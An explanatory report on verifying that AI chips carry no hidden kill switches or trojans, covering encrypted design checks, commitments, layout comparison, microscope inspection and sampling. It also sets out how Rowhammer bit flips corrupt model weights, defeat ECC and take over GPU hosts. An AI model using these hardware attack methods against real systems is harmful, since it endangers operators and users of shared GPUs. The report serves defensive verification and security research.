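*BlindMarket* (Liu, Judson and colleagues, 2026) turns ppSAT into a complete system for checking IP cores before purchase. The vendor (the claimant) and the buyer (the verifier) first agree how many clock cycles to check. The claimant then unrolls its RTL over those cycles and converts the result into a long list of clauses. Each clause gives several conditions, at least one of which must be true, such as "wire 3 is 1 or wire 7 is 0".

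The claimant also gives the verifier a map that assigns numbers to the signals it is willing to name, typically the inputs, the outputs and a few internal signals. Suppose that ℓ₁ is a reset signal and that ℓ₂, ℓ₃ and ℓ₄ are the three bits of a counter one cycle later. The property that a reset sets the counter to zero is then

¬ℓ₁ ∨ (¬ℓ₂ ∧ ¬ℓ₃ ∧ ¬ℓ₄)

The verifier negates this formula and keeps it secret.

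The claimant writes its clauses as two grids of zeros and ones, with one line for each clause and one position in the line for each variable. A 1 in the first grid means that the clause contains the variable, and a 1 in the second means that it contains the variable's negation. The claimant then masks each grid with a random grid *R* of the same size:

masked grid = grid ⊕ *R*

The symbol ⊕ means flipping each bit where *R* has a 1. The verifier downloads the masked grids, which look random. If the vendor offers several designs, oblivious transfer hides which one the verifier chose. The claimant needs new random grids for every session, because two buyers who compared designs masked with the same *R* could cancel *R* out.

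The parties now run the solver as a joint encrypted computation. The verifier enters the masked grids and its formula, and the claimant enters *R*. The computation applies *R* a second time, which removes the mask, and the solver searches for a run of the design that violates the property. Both parties learn whether such a run exists.

Encryption makes the solver very inefficient. An ordinary solver skips clauses that no longer matter, but skipping them would reveal information about the design, so the encrypted solver scans every variable in every clause at each step. Luo and colleagues found that most of the usual ways to speed up a solver were unsuitable for the same reason.

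BlindMarket reduces the work in two ways. The claimant can prune the design by removing everything that cannot affect the signals in the property. The claimant also ranks the control signals, such as resets, and the solver tries values for these first because setting one can make a large part of the circuit irrelevant. Pruning requires the verifier to reveal to the claimant which signal it wants to check, so Liu and colleagues suggest that the verifier request pruning for several designs as decoys.

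### What could it check, and how fast?

Liu and colleagues tested 13 small designs, from a 25-line digital lock to a 7,626-line bus arbiter. The table gives the ranked solver's results for six of them.

| Design | Lines of code | Clock cycles checked | Variables before and after pruning | Time before pruning | Time after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital lock | 25 | 4 | 176 → 176 | 155 seconds | 153 seconds |
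| Traffic light | 52 | 5 | 590 → 550 | 3.3 hours | 2.7 hours |
| Four-request arbiter | 119 | 7 | 1,289 → 1,289 | 4.3 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Debugging controller | 531 | 4 | 2,186 → 2,103 | 4.1 days | 4.0 days |
| Memory controller | 1,786 | 1 | 5,183 → 268 | 37 days | 294 seconds |
| Bus arbiter | 7,626 | 1 | 2,781 → 296 | Timed out | 474 seconds |

The check tested whether a memory controller with a planted fault could wrongly set a bit that puts flash memory to sleep. Pruning cut the time from about 3.2 million seconds (37 days) to 294 seconds. The 37 days are probably an estimate, not a measured run time. They equal 4,365 solver steps at 731.4 seconds each, and the same time per step gives exactly the 169 days listed for the solver without the ranking.

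Without encryption, the same solver checked the unpruned controller in 37.9 seconds, so encryption made the check roughly 84,000 times slower. The solver was a simple one written in Python, and a commercial tool would probably widen the gap.

Pruning helps only when a property depends on a small part of the design. The debugging controller has less than a third as many lines as the memory controller, but almost all of it affects the password check that Liu and colleagues examined. Pruning therefore removed only 4 percent of its variables, and verification still took four days. This is a problem for verifiers because a debugging port is a natural place for a backdoor.

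Liu and colleagues write in the abstract that BlindMarket verified 12 of the 13 designs, but in the body they write that pruning and ranking sped up the checks on 12 of the 13. Their detailed results list all 13 pruned designs as finished. Among the unpruned designs, only the bus arbiter timed out with the ranked solver, so the abstract's figure may come from those runs.

None of the checks covered more than seven clock cycles, so they would all have missed a 500-hour timer. BlindMarket could in principle run an inductive proof, which has no such limit, but the proof would often need a supporting statement about the chip's internal state. Only the claimant can see that state, so the claimant would have to write the statement, although the solver would still check it.

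A failed check would also be hard to interpret. The verifier learns that a violation exists, but not which inputs cause it. If the claimant replies that the violation starts from a state the chip can never reach, the verifier can't tell whether this is true without seeing more of the design.

The solvers are likely to improve. *Towards Practical Privacy-Preserving SAT Solving* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ppSAT fails on formulas of practical size because it supports only the most basic algorithm, and proposes a successor, ppCDCL. For now, encrypted solving might be enough to check the usage allowance in one of Petrie's small off-switch blocks, since pruning would leave little more than a counter. It could not handle the signature-checking circuit, which is difficult even for ordinary solvers.

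### What if the claimant cheats?

BlindMarket assumes that both parties follow the protocol but may try to learn more from the messages than they should. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious party could make the result wrong by entering false data, and they leave this problem to others. The assumption may be reasonable when a vendor wants repeat business, but it is much less reasonable when a verifier suspects a backdoor, because the party under suspicion supplies the formula.

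A dishonest claimant could submit the formula of a clean design and manufacture a different one. It could remove the secret refill while pruning. It could also give the verifier a false map, in which the signal labelled as the licence counter is a copy that controls nothing.

*Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (Shen, Huang and Jin, 2026) points out an even easier trick that works whenever a formula is secret. The claimant adds two contradictory clauses, such as "wire 3 is 1" and "wire 3 is 0". Nothing can satisfy both, so the solver never finds a violation and the design passes every check.

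### Committing to a design

A cryptographic commitment would make cheating harder. The claimant takes its design files *D* and a long random number *r*, and publishes

*c* = *H*(*r*, *D*)

Here *H* is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. In practice nobody can find a second design that gives the same *c*, so the claimant cannot swap designs later. Nobody can work out *D* from *c* either, and the random number stops people from testing guesses at *D* against *c*. The claimant should publish *c* before it knows which properties the verifier will check, because otherwise it could prepare a design to pass those checks.

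The protocol must tie the formula given to the solver to *D*. Otherwise the claimant could submit an unrelated formula, and the commitment would not help. Shen and colleagues show how to make this link for small circuits. The claimant commits to every clause of its secret circuit, then proves, without revealing the circuit, that the circuit's output always matches a public specification.

Two further checks prevent the contradiction trick. The claimant must show that some set of wire values satisfies all the secret clauses, which would be impossible if they contradicted each other. It must also show that the secret clauses share no variables with the public ones except the circuit's inputs and outputs. When the buyer pays, the vendor opens the commitments so the buyer can confirm that the circuit it receives is the one in the proof. Shen and colleagues note that earlier schemes for proving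 test results did not link the proof to the delivered circuit in this way.

This is a stronger guarantee than BlindMarket's, since a circuit that always matches a complete specification cannot contain a secret refill. But proving time rises steeply with circuit size. The proof took 53 seconds for a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers, 7 minutes for 5-bit numbers and 69 minutes for 6-bit numbers. A shortcut that reveals a little about the proof's structure cut the 6-bit time to 24 minutes. AI chips multiply larger numbers, of 8 and 16 bits. The method also covers only circuits that store nothing, which excludes licence counters and timers.

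A buyer can compare the design with the commitment once it receives the design, but a regulator never receives it and needs someone else to make the comparison. The factory is the obvious candidate because it already receives the layout. The claimant would commit to the layout as well as the RTL, and the verifier would need proof that the two are equivalent. The claimant would give *r* to the factory, which would compute *c* from *r* and the layout file it had received, then tell the verifier whether the result matched the claimant's commitment. The verifier would have to trust the factory's answer and would still need evidence that the finished chips follow that layout. Firmware would need its own commitment, and a new one after every update.

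No published method can prove that the RTL and layout of an entire AI chip are equivalent without revealing the design. The verifier's engineers could instead use ordinary tools in a secure room to check the RTL, confirm that the layout matches it and compute *c* themselves, taking out only *c* and their verdict. This looks like the most practical arrangement at present for a whole AI chip, if the claimant is willing to let the engineers see the design. Encrypted solving could be reserved for small blocks that the claimant refuses to show anyone.

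A commitment would also be useful in a later dispute. If a Chinese laboratory found a timer in an H20 and Nvidia had committed to the layout before manufacture, Nvidia could open the commitment to experts whom both sides accept. The experts could see whether the timer was in Nvidia's layout or someone had added it afterwards.

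## How can anyone tell that the manufactured chip matches the design?

A proof that the licence counter in a chip's RTL has no secret refill covers only the RTL. Someone could still add one at almost any step between the RTL and the packaged chip.

Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains*, a study for a German government cybersecurity agency, scored how hard it would be to add a trojan at each step. They rate how much of the design the attacker has to work out, from 1 for someone who holds the RTL to 3 for someone who holds only the layout, and halve that number if the owner can't see the attacker's work. An outside design firm that receives the RTL scores 0.5 and a factory that receives the layout scores 1.5, so the factory's task is rated harder, though both get the top score for possible impact. These scores are judgments,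 not measurements. Sisejkovic and colleagues also assume that the chip's owner is honest, whereas a verifier in a case like the H20 dispute has to consider that the claimant may show inspectors one design and send the factory another.

### Comparing the RTL with the netlist

Equivalence checking covers the step from RTL to netlist. The tool pairs each stored bit in the RTL with the same bit in the netlist. Let *f* be the rule by which the RTL computes the next value of that bit, and *g* the netlist's rule. A solver then looks for stored values *s* and inputs *x* that satisfy

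*f*(*s*, *x*) ⊕ *g*(*s*, *x*) = 1

Since ⊕ gives 1 only when two bits differ, any solution is a case where the two descriptions disagree. The tool does the same for each output. If it finds no solutions, two descriptions that start in the same state will behave identically at every later tick. This is much easier than proving a property of a whole chip, because each question concerns one bit and one tick. Engineers can run the check on complete chips, usually block by block.

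If a malicious tool had added the secret refill to the netlist, the solver would find that the input SECRET refills the counter in the netlist but not in the RTL. A 500-hour timer would need its own stored bits, which would appear in the list of bits without a partner. Someone has to read that list, because legitimate tools also add and merge stored bits.

A trojan that is already in the RTL passes the comparison, because both descriptions contain it. Licensed blocks can also go unchecked, because some vendors deliver them as a finished netlist or layout. The claimant then has no RTL to compare them with, and the tool treats them as black boxes.

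Test circuits leave a less obvious gap. Engineers usually add scan chains to the netlist to link the chip's stored bits, so that factory testers can read and set them. The RTL does not contain these links, so engineers tell the checker to assume that test mode is off. The check then does not cover behaviour that occurs only in test mode, so the verifier needs separate evidence that nobody can switch the finished chip back into that mode.

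### Comparing the netlist with the layout

Engineers check the layout with a method called layout versus schematic. Software identifies the transistors in the drawing by their shapes, traces the metal that connects them, rebuilds a netlist and compares it with the original. An extra gate or a rerouted wire appears as a mismatch.

The tool needs the factory's process design kit, which describes how to draw and recognise each device and usually comes with a library of standard cells, the ready-drawn gates that engineers assemble into a chip. The comparison can succeed even if a cell in the library doesn't perform its labelled function. Sisejkovic and colleagues list an infected library among the threats, although they rate it low when the chip's owner does the design work in-house.

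Outsiders can rarely repeat this check. *ZTEE*, an article from the blockchain research organisation Flashbots, explains that factories keep the kits for their advanced processes secret, and that their confidentiality agreements also cover layouts made with those kits. A company might therefore not be allowed to publish its own layout. Flashbots suggests that the factory could give a few chosen parties access to the layout and the kit. Those parties would then state publicly that the layout follows from a known netlist and that an image of the chip matches the layout. Factories may refuse this too, since they may not want anyone to publish images that reveal a layout.

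The factory also doesn't print exactly the file it receives. It may insert finished blocks from other vendors, fill empty areas with dummy shapes and adjust outlines to suit its equipment. A cryptographic commitment to the layout will match only if the factory computes the fingerprint before making these changes. Somebody then has to compare the adjusted layout with the original.

### Trust in the tools

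A separate equivalence checker can expose changes made by a malicious synthesis tool (the program that turns RTL into a netlist), so the verifier has to trust only the checker. If the same company supplied both, it could make the checker overlook the changes. The verifier should therefore use a checker from another company or write one. Writing a checker is a large job, but it is far easier than writing a synthesis tool, because a checker does not have to produce a good circuit. Some of the solvers used in checkers can also record each step of their proofs, so that a small independent program can check them.

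According to Flashbots, a handful of companies supply the software for advanced chips, and the largest are Synopsys and Cadence. Both are American. A Chinese regulator that checked an American chip with their tools would be relying on the country it suspected, so it would have good reason to pay for its own checker.

Sisejkovic and colleagues think a tool would need to be highly automated to insert a useful trojan, since it has to work out what an unfamiliar design does. But they cite a study in which researchers inserted trojans automatically using standard design tools. AI may make this easier. *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (2026), from a meeting for the US National Science Foundation, says that AI now heavily influences each stage of design and calls for a formal description of possible attacks at each stage.

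### Masks, wafers and packages

Mask makers routinely scan their masks for defects and compare the scans with the data file. A verifier who could watch this would have strong evidence about every chip printed from those masks. But an advanced chip needs dozens of masks, and the factory could secretly swap in a different one for any of them. The scans also can't show the temperatures, chemicals and timing the factory uses.

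Factories measure wafers throughout production to control quality, and some engineers want to use the same data to detect tampering. In *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* (Andersen, Eilertson and colleagues, 2026), a session at a NIST centre, Effendi Leobandung of IBM described a non-destructive way to do this during fabrication. The U.S. Air Force's *MQA Report* describes a broader version, in which engineers collect and analyse data from every step of design and production. The Defense Department was trying it with a commercial factory on a chip for military GPS receivers. The approach could suit a customer who fears a rogue employee or a break-in, but it is much weaker against a dishonest factory, because the factory produces the data.

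Designers can also try to leave no room in a chip's layout for an attacker to insert a trojan. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, 23 designers in four teams tried to harden layouts for a 7-nanometre process, while three specialists tried to fit trojans into them. Even the most heavily optimised layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses.

Rekhi and colleagues single out the testing of finished chips as a stage that needs protection. Even an honest tester can let altered chips through, because ordinary factory tests are designed to find defects and are very unlikely to include the value that triggers a trojan.

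Packaging contractors could still add an antenna or other component beside the finished silicon, according to Sisejkovic and colleagues. This matters for AI chips because their packages are crowded. An H100 package contains stacks of memory as well as the processor, so a verifier who has matched only the processor with its layout has not checked the rest of the package.

### Looking at the chip itself

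The most direct check is to open a finished chip, photograph its circuits with an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the layout. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) measured how well this works on four chips from different manufacturing generations. Engineers label the generations in nanometres, and smaller numbers mean finer circuits.

*Detecting manipulations in microchips*, from Ruhr University Bochum, explains that the researchers could not alter existing chips, so one team altered the layout files instead. They made ten changes for each chip, at random positions. In four places, the altered file showed only filler, the blank cells that occupy unused space, where the chip had a logic cell. In the other six, the file and the chip had different logic cells. The other team then had to find the mismatches without knowing where they were.

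That team milled and etched each chip from the back until its lowest layer was visible, then took thousands of pictures and lined them up with the layout. Logic cells contain vias, small vertical connections that look like bright dots, while filler cells do not. Software therefore searched for added logic by checking for dots where the layout showed filler. It also searched for replaced cells by comparing each cell with a reference picture of the type shown in the layout.

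| Process | Cells | Area examined | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours | 2 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours | 3 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours | 5 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours | 4 hours |

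The team found 37 of the 40 changes, which is impressive given that the changes affected about one cell in 85,000. But the samples are too small to estimate the miss rate precisely. Finding all 30 changes on the three older chips is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 10 percent, and missing three of six replacements at 28 nanometres is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere between about 12 and 88 percent.

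Dirt was also a problem. Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum note that one speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells on the 28-nanometre chip. They expect better results from a clean room and microscopes designed for photographing chips.

The pictures show only the bottom layer, where the transistors are. Someone who changed only the wiring above it would leave every cell in place and could pass this inspection. To check the wiring, a laboratory has to strip the chip and photograph it layer by layer.

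### From one square millimetre to an AI chip

Nvidia's H100 has about 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres of silicon. At the speed of the 28-nanometre test, one microscope would need about three and a half years to photograph the bottom layer. The H100's circuits are also much finer. If the pixels had to be half as wide, there would be four times as many, and the job would take about 14 years. People would also have to check about 300,000 false alarms if the number grew in proportion to the area, and the denser circuits could produce more.

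Using faster microscopes, or many of them, would cut the time. At the original speed, a laboratory with 100 microscopes could photograph a different hundredth of each of 100 chips in about two weeks. Together, the images would give a complete picture of an H100 only if all 100 chips were identical, which is part of what the verifier is trying to establish.

Examining only the circuits that matter most is more realistic. A root of trust or a licence counter might occupy a square millimetre, which would take a day or two to examine. This approach suits a claim that nobody has altered the licence counter, but not a claim that the chip has no kill switch, because a kill switch could be anywhere that the power or clock signals reach.

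AI can help read the pictures, but laboratories need examples to train it, and chip companies don't like to share them. *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026) reports that a model trained only on artificial pictures traced the structures in real ones accurately, and did better than a model trained on the small set of real pictures available. A chip company could give such a model to an outside laboratory without revealing its designs, although the laboratory would still need the layout for the comparison.

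### Changes that a microscope can miss

Some cells with different functions look the same, so better pictures will not solve everything. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) uses the pictures from the 2023 study to compare every pair of cell types with the same width but different functions. After averaging up to 50 pictures of each type to remove noise, it scores each pair's similarity as the share of vias that line up. If 12 of 16 vias match, the score is 0.75.

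Most pairs of cells were easy to tell apart, but five pairs at 28 nanometres had identical via patterns, and the 90- and 40-nanometre libraries each had one such pair. The closest pair at 65 nanometres had a similarity score of 0.97. Many of the look-alikes had opposite functions, such as a cell that passes a signal on unchanged and one that inverts it, so swapping them can reverse the chip's output.

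Dorschel and colleagues showed that in the layout files of Ibex, a small open-source processor, two substitutions at 28 nanometres, or three at 65, were enough to make the processor treat every program as fully privileged. They did not manufacture the altered versions. The fault was always active, so a tester who tried a forbidden operation would have noticed it at once. A trojan activated by a rare trigger would need many more changes, and each would have to swap one look-alike for another to stay invisible.

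The same researchers also improved the original inspection. Their software found all six replaced cells on each of the four chips, including the three that the first study had missed. False alarms for replaced cells fell from 343 to 91 on the 28-nanometre chip and from 136 to 30 on the 90-nanometre chip, but rose from 11 to 16 on the 40-nanometre chip. On the 65-nanometre chip, they rose from 6 to more than 5,000 because the software mistook bright blemishes for vias. Dorschel and colleagues write that false alarms fell on three of the four chips, but their results show a fall on only two.

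A designer can address this by telling the EDA tools not to use any cell that has a look-alike. An attacker could still insert one of those cells, but it would no longer resemble anything that belongs in the design. Excluding nine cell types at 28 nanometres increased the area of the Ibex design by only 0.013 percent and its power use by only 0.022 percent. A verifier could reasonably ask every claimant to exclude look-alike cells. This has to happen before manufacture, so it can't help with chips already on sale.

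Dorschel and colleagues expect finer processes to have more look-alikes. They acknowledge that their evidence, a single 28-nanometre library, is limited. Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison for the processes used to make current AI chips.

*Dopant-level trojans* are harder to see. Dopants are atoms that a factory adds to silicon to control how it conducts. Changing them can alter what a transistor does without changing its shape or wiring, so an ordinary picture still matches the layout. Flashbots points out that destructive analysis has revealed these trojans. Dorschel and colleagues agree that special electron-microscope techniques can make dopants visible, but expect that getting good pictures of them across a whole chip would be costly and difficult. A verifier with access to the factory might do better to inspect the masks that control where the dopants go.

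### Inspection that leaves the chip intact

Examining a chip with an electron microscope destroys it, so no customer can use a chip that has passed the test. X-rays and infrared light could in principle check the actual chips that go into a data centre.

X-ray imaging produces excellent three-dimensional pictures of a chip, including its wiring, but the sharpest methods need a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building. In 2017, researchers at the Swiss Light Source resolved details of 14.6 nanometres in tiny pieces cut out of chips. That would be barely sharp enough for the most advanced processes, where Flashbots says the finest wires repeat every 20 nanometres. Speed is a bigger obstacle. An H100 contains about eight million squares ten micrometres on each side, and even at one minute per square, a scan would take more than 15 years.

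Infrared inspection is much faster but much less sharp. Silicon is transparent to infrared light with a wavelength of roughly 1,000 nanometres or more, so a camera can photograph the circuitry through the back of the chip. An ordinary lens cannot separate details much closer than half a wavelength, or about 500 nanometres, whereas gates in the most advanced processes repeat every 45 nanometres. Covering an H100 at this resolution would take about 1,300 ten-megapixel photographs, or roughly four hours at ten seconds each.

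Such pictures can show where there is logic and empty space, but not what the logic does. This might be enough to catch the secret refill. Flashbots estimates that comparing a 64-bit input with a fixed value takes more than 400 transistors. At the H100's average density, 400 transistors fill a square about two micrometres wide, or four of the smallest details the camera can separate. An attacker could avoid such a patch by scattering the transistors. How well the method works on the finest processes is also still an open question.

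Infrared inspection also requires the back of the chip to be exposed, which rules out some covers and coatings meant to reveal tampering. If someone adds these after the inspection, the customer has to trust that person as well.

### How many chips should a verifier inspect?

If inspection destroys chips, the verifier can examine only a sample. Let *p* be the share of chips that someone has altered. As with random trials in simulation, the chance that *n* randomly chosen chips are all unaltered is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95 percent chance of catching at least one altered chip, the verifier needs

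*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

This assumes a large batch and an inspection that detects every altered chip it examines. If the inspection detects only a share *d* of them, *p* becomes *p* × *d*. The last column of the table uses *d* = 0.5.

| Share of chips altered | Inspections needed if none miss | Inspections needed if half miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |
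| 0.01% | 29,956 | 59,914 |

If a chip costs $30,000, 299 inspections destroy about $9 million worth of chips. A large buyer might accept that loss, but the microscope time would be unacceptable. Inspecting 299 complete H100s would take over 1,000 years at the speed of the 28-nanometre test. Checking only one square millimetre of each would take about 15 months.

Sampling works best when the attacker has altered every chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) regards this as the more serious threat from a hostile state, which could insert a backdoor into an entire production run. Any chip from that run would contain the evidence, so the verifier could concentrate on examining one or two thoroughly. The H20 was a separate product for the Chinese market, so an attacker who wanted to target China could have altered every H20.

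Sampling is unlikely to catch an attacker who needs only a few altered chips. Suppose ten chips out of 100,000 contain a trojan and are meant for one government laboratory. A sample of 299 has about a 3 percent chance of including any of them. To raise this to 95 percent, the verifier would have to destroy about 26,000 chips, or 95,000 if only one were altered.

The verifier can make targeting harder by assigning chips to buyers at random. Flashbots proposes that buyers register in advance and receive chips by lottery after the inspections, so that an attacker who alters ten chips can't choose where they go. The laboratory in the example would then probably receive none of them. The lottery must take place after the last opportunity to swap chips, and it helps little if every chip in the pool goes to the same customer.

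Destructive inspection can also make a reported trojan hard to prove. The inspected chip may no longer work, in which case it cannot use its secret key to prove which chip it was. The manufacturer might then suspect that the inspector had faked the pictures or opened a different chip. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a discussion on Flashbots' forum, raises this problem and suggests a partial answer to the opposite one, in which an inspector approves chips without inspecting them. The organisers would add some deliberately altered chips to the batch, after committing in secret to which ones they were. An inspector who approved those chips would be caught.

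### Swapped chips

An attacker can leave the production run unaltered and replace finished chips before packaging or on the way to the customer. Swapping the bare silicon inside a package is called die substitution. Inspecting a sample of chips from the batch can reveal replacements only if the sample includes them.

The usual defence is to give each piece of silicon an identity and record where it goes. nacicankaya's blog post *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* argues that TSMC's factory records could serve this purpose if the company has kept them. An inspector would read the electronic identity of a chip in a data centre and look it up in those records. Someone might copy an identity, so the scheme depends on records the factory made when it produced the chip and on a signature from each company that handled it.

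In Semiconductor Engineering's *Infusing Trust Into The Supply Chain*, Tom Katsioulas of Archon Design Solutions describes a scheme in which each company would issue a signed certificate when it hands the product on, from wafer to single die to package to circuit board. Each certificate would refer to the previous one and to the device's identity, so a missing or substituted chip would break the chain of certificates.

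Copying is harder if the identity comes from the silicon. A *physical unclonable function* is a circuit that derives a key from tiny manufacturing variations, which no factory can reproduce exactly. Nobody has to load the key from outside, so packaging contractors have no list of keys to steal. Flashbots recommends combining this key with a second one that the chip generates at random, preferably after it has reached the inspector or the operator.

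All this shows that the chip in the server is the one that left the factory, but the certificates will still be valid if the factory put a trojan in the chip before registering it.

### Combining the checks

*Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) explores a way to avoid inspecting the chip. The untrusted chip computes a mathematical proof along with each result, and a slower chip from a trusted source checks the proof. This would catch a trojan that corrupts results, whatever it looks like under a microscope. But the proof covers only the correctness of the results, so a chip could pass every check and still leak its owner's data or stop working after 500 hours.

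*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) models threats from design through manufacturing and identifies the attacks that would do the most damage. It compares the field's existing countermeasures and likewise finds that none gives enough protection by itself. It therefore proposes several layers of checks by neutral authorities, with the strictest checks for the chips and production steps where a successful attack would have the worst consequences.

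The imaging evidence supports combining microscopy with testing, because an attacker would find it harder to evade both than either alone. The always-active fault in the Ibex processor was invisible under the microscope, but a simple test of forbidden operations would have caught it. The secret refill would pass almost any such test, but its comparison circuit needs enough transistors that a microscope has a fair chance of seeing some of them.

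Combining checks helps much less if they share a weakness. A dishonest factory could falsify mask scans, wafer measurements and identity records, so these are not three independent checks. A verifier who distrusts the factory should include at least one check that doesn't rely on its records, such as opening chips bought on the open market.

Dorschel and colleagues suggest an order for spending a limited budget on high-security chips. They put controls on who can change the layout file first, followed by the exclusion of look-alike cells and routine electrical tests. They reserve microscope inspection for cases that justify the expense, and dopant-sensitive imaging for cases that justify a higher one. For an AI chip, this could mean testing every unit electrically and inspecting the root of trust under a microscope on a few hundred. It might also be worth photographing the bottom layer of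 a whole chip once per set of masks, if there is funding for the microscopes.

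## What have outside tests of finished AI chips found?

A verifier who cannot see a chip's design can still buy the chip and try to make it behave in ways that contradict its maker's claims. Engineers call this black-box testing because the tester works only from the chip's inputs and outputs.

| What the verifier does | What this can reveal | A claim it could refute |
|---|---|---|
| Times programs | Speed, and hidden details such as how the memory is arranged | "No program exceeds the export limit." |
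| Measures power | Whether the power drawn depends on a secret key | "Power measurements reveal nothing about the keys." |
| Probes interfaces | Data on the connection to memory, or a factory mode that nobody locked | "Nobody can return the chip to its factory mode." |
| Reads the firmware | Commands missing from the manual, unless the maker encrypted the firmware | "There is no remote shutdown command." |
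| Attacks the memory | Whether one program can change another's data | "Customers who share a GPU cannot affect each other." |

As in simulation, one successful attack disproves a claim, but a failed attack shows only that this tester found no way into this sample with these settings and this firmware. Such tests can therefore confirm a sample's speed, but they can rarely confirm that something can never happen. Recent attacks on GPU memory show that a reassuring result can quickly go out of date.

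### How one flipped bit ruins a model

GPU memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, in cells packed into rows. If a program reads one row often enough in a short time, charge can leak from cells in nearby rows, flipping some of their bits. Security researchers call this Rowhammer and have used it against ordinary computers for more than a decade. It lets a program change data it has no permission to write.

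*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports the first such flips in the memory of an Nvidia GPU. The University of Toronto researchers used the A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory that cloud companies also rent out. Nvidia doesn't publish how the card arranges data in memory, so they worked it out from small differences in read times. They attacked four sections of the memory and flipped eight bits.

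Eight bits out of billions sounds harmless, but a single one can ruin an AI model if it falls in the wrong part of a weight (one of the numbers a model learns in training). In the 16-bit format the researchers attacked, the value of an ordinary weight is

value = (−1)^*s* × 2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *m*/1024)

where *s* is one bit for the sign, *e* is a five-bit exponent and *m* is a ten-bit fraction. Flipping the top bit of *e* from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. A weight of 0.02 becomes about 1,311 and swamps everything around it.

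Lin and colleagues tried four of their flips on five image-recognition models. Two of the flips hit that top exponent bit. One cut the accuracy of the ResNet50 model from 80.26 percent to 0.08 percent, and the other cut it to 0.02 percent. Random guessing would score about 0.1 percent, because the test has 1,000 categories. The other two flips landed in the fraction *m* and changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

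The widely quoted fall in accuracy "from 80% to 0.1%" is the worst result of 50 attempts, each of which hit a different weight, but eight attempts were usually enough to destroy nearly all of a model's accuracy. More important caveats are that the attacker had to run a program on the same GPU as the victim and that the card's error-correcting code (ECC) was off. ECC stores extra bits that let the memory repair any single flipped bit in a small group of data. Lin and colleagues found that it slowed AI programs on the A6000 by 3 to 10 percent, and it also takes up about 6.5 percent of the memory, so many owners leave it off.

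The researchers told Nvidia about the problem in January 2025, and the company confirmed it. Nvidia published an advisory on 9 July, according to The Register's *Nvidia warns its GPUs* (2025). It urged customers to switch on ECC and said the risk varied with the memory device, the platform and the settings (The Hacker News, 2025). Switching on ECC did stop this particular attack, but the flaw is in the memory cells and no software patch can fix it, as Osborne (2026) writes in *AI's hidden attack surface*.

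The team found no bit flips on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different type of memory, or on a laptop RTX 3080. They could not tell why. The memory might have been sturdier, had a better defence, or hidden the flips through built-in error correction.

### From eight flips to control of the server

Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) showed in *GPUBreach* that flipped bits can also give an attacker control of the GPU's memory. They attacked the A6000 again, still with ECC off, and corrupted the tables that record which program may use which part of the memory, which let an ordinary program read and change all of it. They stole secret keys from one of Nvidia's encryption libraries. They also altered a single instruction in a mathematics library, which cut the accuracy of models from as much as 80 percent to zero.

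Lin and colleagues then took control of the host computer. Servers can use a circuit called an IOMMU to limit which parts of main memory a GPU can access. The attack worked even with this circuit on, because Nvidia's driver on the host trusted data that the GPU could change. They reported the attack in November 2025. Google paid them a $600 reward, and Nvidia replied that it might update its security notice. They had also found two cloud companies renting out cards of this kind with ECC off by default.

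Nvidia's advice still held, since ECC blocked all of these attacks. In August 2026, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presented an attack that defeated ECC. It produced far more bit flips on the same model of card than any earlier attack, including GeForge and GDDRHammer, which were developed by other groups.

The number of flips matters because ECC on these cards appears to protect data in words of 16 bytes. It corrects one flip in a word and detects two, but three can mislead it into "repairing" the word to a wrong value. Suppose *F* flips land at random among the *W* words in a gigabyte, where *W* is about 67 million. There are about *F*²/2 pairs of flips, and each pair has a chance of 1/*W* of landing in the same word, so

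expected double flips ≈ *F*² / (2*W*)

The last column of the table applies this formula to the flip rates that Lin and colleagues list.

| Attack on the A6000 | Flips per gigabyte, ECC off | Expected double flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 | 0.000002 |
| GeForge (2026) | 18 | 0.000002 |
| GPUBreach (2026) | 45 | 0.00002 |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | 758 | 0.004 |
| GPUThor (2026) | 114,488 | 98 |

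The formula is crude but fits the evidence fairly well. It predicts about 265 double flips in the quarter of a gigabyte that the researchers tested on a related card, the A5000, and they counted 306. Because the number of double flips grows with the square of the flip rate, ECC went from ample to inadequate in about a year, although the card had not changed.

With ECC switched on, the attack caused about one error an hour that the A6000 could detect but not repair. Each error put the GPU out of use until someone reset it. The researchers also found a triple bit flip that ECC silently turned into a wrong value, and they used it to take full control of the host. Finding suitable flips took about four days, and the takeover took less than two minutes.

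Lin and colleagues tested the takeover with ECC enabled on only one of their four cards, the A6000. They had rented the other three from a cloud company that gave them no way to enable ECC. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) incorrectly reports that the takeover worked with ECC enabled on all four.

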